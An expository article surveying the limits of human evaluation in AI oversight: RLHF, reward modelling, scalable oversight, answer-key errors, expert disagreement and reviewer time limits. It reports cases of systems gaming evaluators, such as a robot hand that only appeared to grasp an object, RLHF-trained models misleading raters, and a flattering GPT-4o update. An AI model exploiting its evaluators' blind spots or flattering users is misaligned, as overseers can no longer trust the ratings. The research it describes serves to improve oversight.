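# Limits of human evaluation in the oversight of AI: difficult tasks, limited time and partial observation

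## How human judgement is used to train and check AI systems

Human evaluation of AI means asking people to judge an AI system's output, then using their judgements to train the system or decide whether it is fit for release. Developers rely on it because most useful tasks have no built-in score. A game of Go has a winner and a sum is right or wrong, but nobody has a formula for a helpful reply or a sensible business plan, though people can often recognise one when they see it.

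Developers use the judgement of human evaluators to train or check AI systems, but evaluators make mistakes. They may lack the knowledge to spot an error, or have three minutes for a job that needs an hour. They may also see only the final message from a system that spent hours running commands on a server. Their judgements still go into the data, and the usual training procedure doesn't distinguish well-founded approvals from mistaken ones.

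### Training on comparisons

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system to produce what evaluators, or a model of them, rate highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed a version for Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their software picks pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of the system's behaviour. A contractor says which clip is better, that the two are equally good, or that the clips can't be compared. The researchers use these answers to train a second neural network, the reward model, to give the preferred clip a higher score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the system, by trial and error, to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly. All three processes run at the same time, so the contractor compares new clips as the behaviour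 changes, and the new answers are used to update the reward model.

The reward model reduces the amount of human labour needed. Reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, and no one can watch all of it. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, spending three to five seconds on each comparison. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same work, describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. These took an evaluator less than an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring rule for backflips by hand, but it produced a clumsier flip.

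In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied similar steps to the language model GPT-3. Forty contractors wrote example answers, which the researchers used for the first stage of training. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used its scores to train the language model further. Contractors preferred the outputs of a version trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model had mostly acquired the preferences of the contractors and the researchers.

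RLHF is now one of several stages of training that follow a language model's initial training on text prediction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides these stages into imitation of example answers, preference training (which includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Preference training shapes tone, style and other qualities that are hard to specify. Developers use both people and AI systems as raters. Where human judgement sets the standard, its quality limits the quality of the result.

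People also check systems before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT updates were checked at the time: automated test sets, hands-on sessions with in-house experts, and trials that measured users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and their side-by-side preferences. An update to the model GPT-4o went through all of these checks in April 2025. The test sets generally looked good and the trial users liked the new version, though some of the experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it, found that it flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, and began withdrawing it three days later. The trials were poorly suited to catching this fault because they measured whether users liked the new version, and flattery pleases users. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause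 the problem, including a new training signal based on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

### From choices to scores

Fitting a reward model requires an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they value. The standard one gives the probability that an evaluator prefers output A to output B as

P(A ≻ B) = σ(β × (G(A) − G(B))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here G(A) is the return of A, its total value by the evaluator's own standards, and G(B) is the return of B. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The positive number β fixes how closely choices follow differences in value. If A is better by one unit and β is 1, the evaluator picks A 73% of the time. With β at 3 the figure is 95%, and with β at 0.1 it is 52%, hardly better than a coin toss. When A and B are equally good the probability is one half whatever β is. (Lambert's book,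 like much of the technical literature, also uses β for something unrelated, the strength of a penalty that keeps a system close to its starting point during training.)

Statisticians know the formula as the Bradley–Terry model. Elo chess ratings work on the same principle, so the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. RLHF researchers call an evaluator who chooses this way "Boltzmann-rational".

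To fit the reward model, developers substitute its scores for the returns and adjust it to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The penalty for a single comparison is −ln σ(score of the chosen output − score of the rejected one). Suppose the reward model scores output A at 2 and output B at 1. If the evaluator chose A, the penalty is 0.31. If the evaluator chose B, the penalty is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other and, if evaluators keep choosing B, past each other.

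With enough comparisons, one can also use the formula in reverse, to infer differences in return from people's choices. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why, drawing on an earlier proof. Each value of σ corresponds to exactly one difference in return, so if β is known, one can calculate the size of A's advantage from a 73% preference for A. Adding the same constant to every return would leave all the choices unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine that constant, but it does not affect which behaviour is best.

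The guarantee depends on evaluators' errors being random. The formula assumes that evaluators err often when two outputs are close in quality and almost never when they are far apart. Christiano and colleagues considered this too generous and also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the probability of a correct choice at 95% however large the difference. Both kinds of error average out as comparisons accumulate, but a shared misconception does not. If evaluators pick a worthless answer 73% of the time because it sounds authoritative, the calculation will give that answer an advantage of one unit, and further comparisons will only make the wrong number more precise. Lang and colleagues accept that the formula does not describe real people accurately, but they regard it as an optimistic assumption and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as the ones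 they derive from it.

### True quality, human rating and learned reward

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse. True quality is what the developers actually want, such as correct answers. Establishing it typically takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive to do at scale. The human rating is one evaluator's judgement under ordinary working conditions. The learned reward is a cheap automatic prediction of that rating, and it is the quantity that training optimizes.

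Their programming experiment shows how much the three can differ. A program counted as truly correct if it passed all of its problem's test cases, 34 on average. The human ratings came from students who had ten minutes per program and who, in a pilot study, wrote an average of 2.4 simple test cases for each one. The researchers had too few ratings to train a reward model, so they built a stand-in that accepted any program passing the two simplest tests. The stand-in predicted the human ratings better than true correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.49. The ratings of different people correlated with each other only slightly better, at 0.63.

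A more accurate reward model predicts human ratings better, but it does not make those ratings a better measure of true quality. Even a perfect reward model would reproduce every mistake its evaluators make. Wen and colleagues point out that these mistakes are also harder to notice than errors in the reward model. A person can inspect and reject an output that exploits a quirk of the reward model, but inspection does not help when the output exploits the person's own blind spot.

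Researchers measure an evaluator's accuracy against gold labels, the answers they treat as correct. Take ten outputs, six of them correct and four wrong, and an evaluator who accepts seven:

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs (6) | 5 | 1 (false negative) |
| Wrong outputs (4) | 2 (false positives) | 2 |

The evaluator has made three errors in ten, an error rate of 30%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts, here two out of four, or 50%. The false negative rate is the share of correct outputs that the evaluator rejects, here one out of six, or about 17%. The false positive rate is different from the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which is two out of seven, or about 29%.

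The error rate alone can mislead. Someone who rejected three of the correct outputs and all of the wrong ones would also have an error rate of 30%, but a false positive rate of zero. The difference between these two people matters a lot for training. A false negative discards good work and can teach a system to avoid things it should do. A false positive rewards bad work that looks good, which encourages the system to produce more of it.

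### Scalable oversight

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) first set out the problem of "scalable oversight", using the example of an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot's reward would depend on how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so developers rely on signs that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The worry in 2016 was mainly that careful judgements, though possible, took too long to request often.

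Three papers from 2018 dealt with tasks that a person cannot judge reliably even after a careful look. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, gave economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples of work that can be "beyond human scale". Irving, Christiano and Amodei, in *AI safety via debate*, ordered tasks from those a person can demonstrate, to those a person can judge but not do, such as a simulated robot's backflip, to those where the answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to detect. Leike, Krueger and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, assumed that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, and proposed that AI assistants help the evaluator where the outcome is too complex to evaluate directly.

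Scalable oversight now usually means supervision that stays reliable after AI systems reach and pass broadly human-level performance. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term in this sense. Some researchers prefer the term "amplified oversight", which appears in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

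### What an evaluator can lack

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) considers what an evaluator would need to report the true value of a system's behaviour. It begins with the trajectory, the full sequence of states that the system passes through while doing a task. A trajectory's return is the sum of the features the evaluator cares about, each weighted by how much the evaluator values it. Suppose an evaluator values correctness in a financial report at 5 and readability at 1. A readable report with wrong figures has a return of 1, but an evaluator who believes the figures are right will rate it at 6.

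Human evaluation can go wrong because the evaluator does not see the whole trajectory and has to judge from an observation, meaning the part or trace of it that they receive. It can also go wrong when the evaluator sees everything but lacks the competence to judge it. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, which a person may read in full without being able to say whether it is correct. Finally, an evaluator may know exactly what happened but lack access to their own values, and so be unable to score it. The first two problems are the subject here. The third is different because knowing more about the output would not resolve uncertainty about one's own values.

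Lang and Forré do not list lack of time separately, but it can limit either what an evaluator sees or how well they assess it. An evaluator with three minutes for a long document may leave half of it unread, or may read all of it but not have time to check the argument.

The standard example of an evaluator's mistaken belief comes from the 2017 experiments, which OpenAI described in a blog post. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it moved between the camera and the object, where it appeared on video to be grasping it. Evaluators gave this positive feedback, and training reinforced it. The learned reward was high and accurately predicted the human rating, even though the true quality of the behaviour was nil. OpenAI wrote that such behaviour can "trick the evaluators", but this doesn't require any intention to deceive. The hand only had to happen to reach that position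 and score well there. Lang and Forré attribute the error to what the evaluators believed, since their feedback would have been right for the behaviour they thought they were watching.

OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. A clearer picture was enough because the evaluators already knew what a grasp was. It would not help the reader of the mathematical proof, who can already see every line.

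## Judging work beyond one's own competence

The case for training on human judgement rests partly on the idea that checking work is easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues assumed in 2018 that this holds for many tasks, and for some it clearly does. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone given the answer 83 × 97 can check it by multiplying, without knowing how to look for factors.

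Programs can be nearly as easy to check, because an evaluator can run them. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, gives the example of a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If it receives 15 and 20 and doesn't return 5, it is wrong. Returning 5 is much weaker evidence that it is right, since a function that always returned 5 would also pass. Tests show that a program is correct only if they cover every way it could fail, and someone has to know enough to write them. The students who rated programs for Wen and colleagues wrote only a few simple tests.

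### Where checking is as hard as doing

Multiplying the factors is a good way to check a factorisation because it takes less knowledge than finding them. A lot of work cannot be checked so easily. Huyen notes that most people can tell when a first grader's mathematics is wrong, but few can do so for PhD-level mathematics. Similarly, an evaluator can easily reject a gibberish summary of a book, but may have to read the book to find out whether a coherent summary is accurate.

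Long technical arguments are especially hard to judge. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025), a study of language models on physics problems, reports that human experts often have to work through a long solution in detail themselves before they can spot its errors. Checking the solution then takes about as much effort as producing it, and a person who couldn't have produced it can't check it either.

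The difficulty of evaluation also depends on whether the evaluator judges an outcome or a step. Huyen points out that it is easier to see who won a game of chess than to judge the strength of a single move, and expects outcome checks to become more common as AI systems complete whole tasks. That seems right for games and restaurant bookings, but checking outcomes helps less with an economic policy, whose results take years to arrive and are hard to separate from the effects of other events.

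Some tasks have no clear criterion of success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls these "fuzzy", meaning that a good output is hard to specify and reasonable experts may disagree about it. "Crisp" tasks have clear criteria on which experts reliably agree. The paper's examples of fuzzy tasks include identifying objects in images and drawing out the implications of a research paper, which are very different for oversight. Almost everyone can recognise a cat, even though nobody can define one in terms of pixels. The simulated robot's backflip was also hard to specify but easy to recognise, and human feedback suits such tasks well.

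An evaluator of the research paper may have no definition to apply and may also err consistently in one direction, for instance by trusting a conclusion because the statistics look sophisticated. A task is hard to supervise in this sense when it lacks clear criteria for success and human judgement of it is systematically flawed. AI safety research contains many fuzzy tasks because researchers want to know whether a system will behave badly once people are using it, and they have to infer this from substitutes such as behavioural tests and experiments on weaker models.

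### What an evaluator cannot tell apart

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) defines the limit mathematically. A perception map P sends each item s that an evaluator might be shown to what the evaluator perceives, P(s). Two items s and s′ are equivalent for this evaluator, written s ≡ s′, when P(s) = P(s′). This sorts the items into groups, and the evaluator cannot tell items in the same group apart.

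Now let f be any verdict that the evaluator computes from what they perceive, so that f(s) = g(P(s)) for some rule g. Mahran's Lemma 4 is that

if s ≡ s′, then f(s) = f(s′).

Because P(s) and P(s′) are identical, the evaluator's rule g gives the same result for both. This proves the lemma, which is nearly trivial but holds for every possible g. Better pay, a longer rubric or greater care may change the rule an evaluator applies, but no rule can distinguish two items when the evaluator sees the same thing for both.

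Here are two short proofs about a whole number n.

- Proof 1: n is divisible by 3 and by 8. Therefore n is divisible by 3 × 8 = 24.
- Proof 2: n is divisible by 4 and by 6. Therefore n is divisible by 4 × 6 = 24.

Only Proof 1's conclusion follows. Proof 2 fails for 12, which is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24. A number divisible by two others is guaranteed to be divisible by their product only if those two have no common factor greater than 1, and 4 and 6 share the factor 2.

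A judge who has never heard of this condition and believes that the step always works will confirm the multiplication, recognise the rule, and conclude that both are correct in each proof. If the verdict depends only on these checks, both proofs must receive the same verdict, so the judge either accepts the wrong proof along with the good one or rejects both. Choosing at random is no better, because a judge who accepts each such proof with probability p has a false positive rate of p and a false negative rate of 1 − p, which always add up to 100%.

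The judge can see that the two proofs contain different digits. In Mahran's strict sense, a reader who could copy out both proofs distinguishes them, so the example works only because P here stands for the mental note. Mahran stresses that being able to distinguish things is necessary but not sufficient for competence. Real evaluators may notice a difference without knowing that it matters, so they can do worse than the lemma requires.

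Mahran extends the idea to tests. A test has a set of cases and an acceptance rule G, which gives the set G(s) of acceptable replies to each case s. The test is gradable by an evaluator if s ≡ s′ implies G(s) = G(s′), meaning that cases that look alike to the evaluator have the same acceptable replies. Suppose an AI system has to say whether each of the two proofs is valid. The acceptable replies are "valid" for the first and "invalid" for the second, but the two cases look the same to the judge, so the test is not gradable by that judge. If the system answers both correctly, the judge will mark one answer wrong.

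The judge need not stay ignorant. The judge could find 12 by trying a few small numbers, or look up the missing condition in a textbook. An answer key would also be enough, since the judge would then need only to tell apart cases whose reference answers differ, which here means reading the digits. The two proofs shown side by side count as a new item, and the lemma does not limit what the judge may notice about the pair. A second judge may also help. Mahran proves that an added observer increases what a group can distinguish if and only if that observer can tell apart some pair that the existing members together cannot, so another judge with the same misconception would add nothing.

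The lemma is also silent on how often evaluators meet such pairs, which only experiments can show.

### Recognising the right answer

One measure comes from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that Rein, Hou and colleagues published in 2023 and designed to be "Google-proof". According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with PhDs answered 65% correctly, and skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly even though they could search the web. The questions are multiple-choice with four options, so guessing would give 25%.

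The non-experts only had to recognise the right answer among four options, but even with unrestricted web access they scored just nine percentage points above chance. This result does not show how non-experts would do on technical questions in general, because these questions were written to be hard to answer with a search engine.

In 2023 the experts could still count as the more reliable judges. GPT-6 Astra now scores 96.3% on the 198-question Diamond subset, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated". The model's score and the experts' 65% are not directly comparable because, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the subset contains questions that the expert validators got right and that at most one of three non-experts did.

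Suppose that on the same 100 questions a model is right 96 times and an expert 65 times, and the expert marks the model wrong whenever they disagree. The expert would reject at least 31 correct answers (96 − 65) and at most 4 wrong ones.

### Errors in the answer key

Developers often avoid this problem by asking experts to write the answers in advance, so that a program or a less qualified person can mark the work. The quality of the marking then depends on the experts who wrote the answers.

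*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, gave the right final answer to 49 of them. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they checked these disagreements with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, and in every such case the corrected solution agreed with the model's. A training process that used the original answer key without this check would have penalised correct answers.

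A larger audit suggests that this is common. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, gave questions from six physics benchmarks to physicists in the relevant subfields. Of 308 apparent errors by a model, the physicists attributed only 19 to the model, 194 to flawed questions or reference solutions, and 95 to the marking. In one case, a program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the same quantity written as √6P/18. Many of the flawed questions lacked a necessary assumption. Specialists had written the questions in the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the six benchmarks, but the auditors still had to drop 86 of its 202 questions.

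The official solutions to another benchmark, CritPt, were unavailable, so the auditors derived their own for 56 of its 70 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% against these solutions, with the wording of the problems unchanged. Its published score on all 70 was 32%.

For four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions on which the markers had rejected every one of the model's attempts, so they would not have seen a wrong answer that a faulty key had accepted. Their figures are therefore strong evidence of false negatives but provide little evidence about how common false positives are, and false positives are the greater danger in training.

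Expert reviewers can miss errors in mathematics too. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and other experts reviewed. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed in June, and the changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, or 42% of the original 350. The collection had changed since 2024, so the two error rates do not describe exactly the same problems, but the rise from 5% to 42% is hard to explain unless the second reviewers missed most of the errors.

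### Experts who apply different standards

In physics and mathematics, specialists usually agree that an answer key is wrong once someone has pointed out the error. Other subjects have fewer shared standards for settling disagreements. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies that four language models had written to invented messages about suicide, self-harm, psychosis, addiction and other mental health conditions. The psychiatrists discussed the rating scales and practised together for 90 minutes. Each then rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

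The researchers measured agreement in two ways. The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or random error. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. Krippendorff's α is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less agreement than that.

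| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| All eight factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 |

Only about 27% of the variation in a single psychiatrist's ratings reflected the replies themselves. Part of this may be due to the material, since this share, the intraclass correlation (ICC), also falls when the replies are of similar quality. But the disagreement was worst on boundaries, meaning how openly a reply acknowledges the limits of an AI system, and there it had a clear pattern. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional.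 A colleague was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 replies that this colleague gave a 4, the stricter psychiatrist gave 163 a 2.

Jafari and colleagues argue that more discussion would not fix this, because the psychiatrists understood the task and held different views about what an AI should do. One of them remarked that "there's no blood test for a good response". The argument may be too pessimistic about the boundaries factor. A rubric could state whether a reply has to include the reminder, and agreement would probably rise. But the rubric's writer would then have decided the clinical question, and higher agreement would not show that the decision was correct.

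The paper also emphasises that disagreement was greater on dangerous topics. Ratings differed from their average by about 0.60 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, and by 0.46 for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The difference is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale. The study had three raters, all trained in the United States, so it shows that qualified people can disagree in this way but not how widespread such disagreement is. No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so the researchers could not measure how consistent each one was.

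### What human reviewers checked in ten AI-generated proofs

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with proofs by one of its models. The proof-checking program Lean has accepted formal versions of the principal results, so their correctness does not depend on human reviewers' judgment. This makes them a useful case for studying how much people can check unaided.

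Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 reviews covering all ten chapters of OpenAI's manuscript. They had helped write some of these reviews, so they are not independent of what they audit. No confirmed mathematical error in a main result remained. But the reviews varied widely in depth, and three chapters had only one review each. A reviewer of Chapter 1 independently calculated a central constant and got the same value, but did not re-derive every estimate the argument depends on. Reviewers of Chapter 2 recommended further checks by specialists in particular areas.

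One reviewer of Chapter 8 asked for minor revisions, and the other asked for major ones because several analytic steps were too compressed to verify independently. The second reviewer had no counterexample and did not claim that the theorem was false. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the human verification of that chapter as incomplete and refuse to average the two recommendations.

Most training data would not preserve the distinction between "verified" and "no error found". An evaluator who has to approve or reject a proof cannot report that they followed the first half and saw nothing wrong in the rest. Their approval looks the same whether they reconstructed the argument or could no longer follow it after the second page.

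Chapter 6 describes the opposite mistake, in which a reviewer objected to a correct formula. The formula contained the probability of failing a condition, with failure marked by a bar over a symbol. The software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the reviewer saw the probability of success and reported an error in an early review. The objection was sound for the formula the reviewer saw. After the extraction, a correct manuscript and a mistaken one would have looked identical, and as Mahran's lemma implies, the reviewer could only give them the same verdict. The reviewers withdrew the objection after a look at the typeset page.

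### What a panel of experts adds

There is good evidence that using more and better experts helps with these problems. Ansari and colleagues found 194 flaws by matching each question to a specialist, and Chandra and colleagues corrected their answer key by going back to the people who knew each problem best. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems, so only a panel could cover them.

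Epoch AI recommends evaluating AI work with the practices that professions already use to judge their own members' work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI systems' solutions by the same criteria they used for the human contestants, and this went smoothly. The judges could draw on decades of accumulated practice and already had solutions to the problems.

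Mahran's result on added observers suggests choosing panel members who differ in what they can distinguish, since adding members doesn't help by itself. But the result describes what a panel could tell apart if it used everything its members noticed, and a vote may not do that. If three judges vote on the two-divisor proofs and only one of them knows about common factors, the other two will outvote that judge and the panel will accept the faulty proof.

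Discussion can help the panel here. If the third judge tells the others to try n = 12, they can confirm the flaw in seconds, without the knowledge they would have needed to find it. Checking is therefore easier than doing in this case. The critical reviewer of Chapter 8 had nothing so easy to check. The reviewer objected that certain steps needed fuller justification, and judging whether they do takes roughly as much expertise as supplying it.

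Discussion among the psychiatrists would have to settle a difference in values. Jafari and colleagues suggest keeping each rating together with a description of the rater's approach, and sending the most disputed cases for closer human review. This preserves information that averaging would lose. The developer must still decide which approach the system should follow, and adding more psychiatrists to the panel would not make that choice for them.

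Sometimes the right experts are not available. Ansari and colleagues left 14 of CritPt's 70 problems unaudited because they had too few people in the relevant subfields, but they knew which problems they had not covered. Mahran points out that approval from an evaluator who is not discerning enough for a task looks exactly like approval from an adequate one. Even the expert mathematicians who carried out FrontierMath's second reviews could not have learned from their own reviews that the estimated error rate of 1 in 20 was probably far too low.

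## Errors from limited time and attention

An evaluator may know enough to find an error and still miss it. Finding it may take longer than they have, or they may stop looking too soon because the last fifty outputs were fine.

### What reviewers skip when time is short

A careful evaluator reads the output and checks selected parts before judging it. Suppose an answer of 1,000 words makes 12 factual claims, one of which is false. Reading it takes about four minutes and looking up each claim takes two, so a full review takes 28 minutes. An evaluator with ten minutes can check three claims and, choosing them at random, has a 25% chance of including the false one. An evaluator with three minutes won't finish reading. Wen and colleagues set limits of three minutes for one task and ten for another.

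Evaluators usually check the claims that look doubtful instead of picking at random. This raises their chance of catching the false claim above 25% if false claims tend to look doubtful. But if the false claim comes with an exact date and no sign of hesitation, they will probably use their three checks on other claims.

Comparing two answers takes more work than judging one. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the usual side-by-side screen requires the evaluator to read both answers in full, remember what each one said, find the corresponding passages and weigh every difference. With long texts, people may skim, forget details or fail to compare every part.

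Scientific peer reviewers who are short of time often don't inspect code or cross-check the literature, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) note in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. The 82 papers in their study had a median length of 8,500 words, and 74% came with code.

### Planted errors in medical papers

Medical journals have tested their reviewers by putting known errors into papers. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. No one found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to the number of weaknesses they found.

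In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analysed a larger trial at the *BMJ* in which 607 reviewers received the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found on average 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often caught biased randomisation, an unfair method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not, so many of the more favourable verdicts came from reviewers who had missed a major flaw.

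These reviewers had far more time than most people who rate AI output. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, reports that those in the *BMJ* trial spent an average of 108.5 minutes on a paper without training and 116.9 minutes with it. Extra time does not guarantee a thorough check, though neither trial tested how the same reviewer performs with more or less time. The counts may also understate what reviewers noticed, since someone who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the rest.

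Training helped only a little. The *BMJ* trial compared face-to-face training and a self-study package with no training. Both trained groups found more major errors than the control group, but according to a summary by ASAPbio, an organisation that works on scientific publishing, the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. A Cochrane review of ten studies concludes that training may slightly improve error detection.

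Kim and colleagues split ordinary reviews into separate criticisms and found that another human reviewer of the same paper raised only 25.8% of the points the first had raised. If every problem were equally easy to notice and reviewers worked independently, that figure would estimate the share of all problems that one reviewer finds. It is close to the 25% in Godlee's trial and the 29% for the first paper in Schroter's. The match may be partly coincidence, because some problems are much easier to notice than others and many criticisms are matters of opinion.

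Of the experiments on attention, the ones with journal reviewers are the closest to reviewing AI output, since a qualified person reads a long technical text and looks for faults in its reasoning. An evaluator with ten minutes for a comparable text would probably miss more faults than the journal reviewers did. The reviewers' miss rates don't apply to short answers to simple questions, which are easier to check than a clinical trial.

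### Length, fluency and confidence

Evaluators who can't check everything have to judge partly by appearance. A long answer from a person usually took effort, and people who write fluently and confidently about a subject often know it. But a language model can write a fluent, detailed paragraph whether or not the content is right, so these signs are less useful for judging its work.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness, and found that people were less likely to notice factual errors in the more assertive ones. People may also favour longer answers, so when Shi and colleagues chose pairs of answers for their experiments, they left out those whose lengths differed by more than 30 words.

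The wording of a prompt can greatly affect how people rate it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

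Ghafouri and colleagues also searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, for identical exchanges that the same person had rated more than once. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed this as a "non-attitude", an answer from someone who has no opinion to report but has to enter a number. They classed 25 of 44 large discrepancies this way. Another 14 looked like opinions formed on the spot, which depended on what people happened to be thinking about. Such people may be paying attention, and the researchers report that inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks.

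When the same person scored two closely similar items, a gap of at least 15 points was counted as an inconsistency. This happened in 20% of the pairs from the PRISM dataset and 36% of those from the PluriHarms dataset. Some of the PluriHarms pairs differed in meaning as well as wording, so not every gap is a mistake.

Inconsistency in PluriHarms went with lower harm ratings, so it would not average out. The less consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. (The paper's abstract presents the 13 points as the shift from removing inconsistent annotators, but the analysis reports a difference between the two groups.) Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. For example, if three people on a panel of five call a prompt harmless and two of those three are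 inconsistent, removing those two turns a 3–2 majority for "harmless" into a 2–1 majority for "harmful".

The flipped labels are not necessarily correct. Someone who rates every prompt 100 for harm is perfectly consistent, so people who use only the top of the scale could account for part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't easily screen for it when hiring. Showing people some items twice would test for inconsistency more directly.

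### Splitting long answers into claims

Shi and colleagues built DxHF, an interface designed to reduce the work of comparing long answers. It uses GPT-4 to split each answer into claims that each contain one piece of information. For example, "He has written and directed two short films" becomes one claim about writing and another about directing. The interface keeps the full text on the screen, shows claims that are less relevant to the question in lighter grey, and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers.

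Shi and colleagues tested the method of splitting answers into claims on simulated evaluators before testing it on people. They simulated the evaluators with a language model and the Boltzmann choice formula, in which a higher β means that choices follow quality more closely. Splitting answers improved the evaluators' accuracy when β was below 2, and the benefit levelled off when β was above 3. This suggested that the method would mainly help people who were unsure.

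In the main experiment, 160 people each compared ten pairs of answers, five with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. Their choices matched the gold label 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it. Guessing would give 50%. Among the 138 people who were less than fully certain of at least some answers, agreement with the gold label was 6.4 percentage points higher with DxHF. People took 18 seconds longer per comparison with DxHF.

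The improvement and the extra time per comparison are both modest, but a developer who collects 100,000 comparisons would pay for an extra 500 hours of work. The study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the claims and how much from spending longer on the task. The gold labels were human preferences from a public dataset that Anthropic collected, so a higher score means closer agreement with earlier evaluators, who may have made some of the same mistakes.

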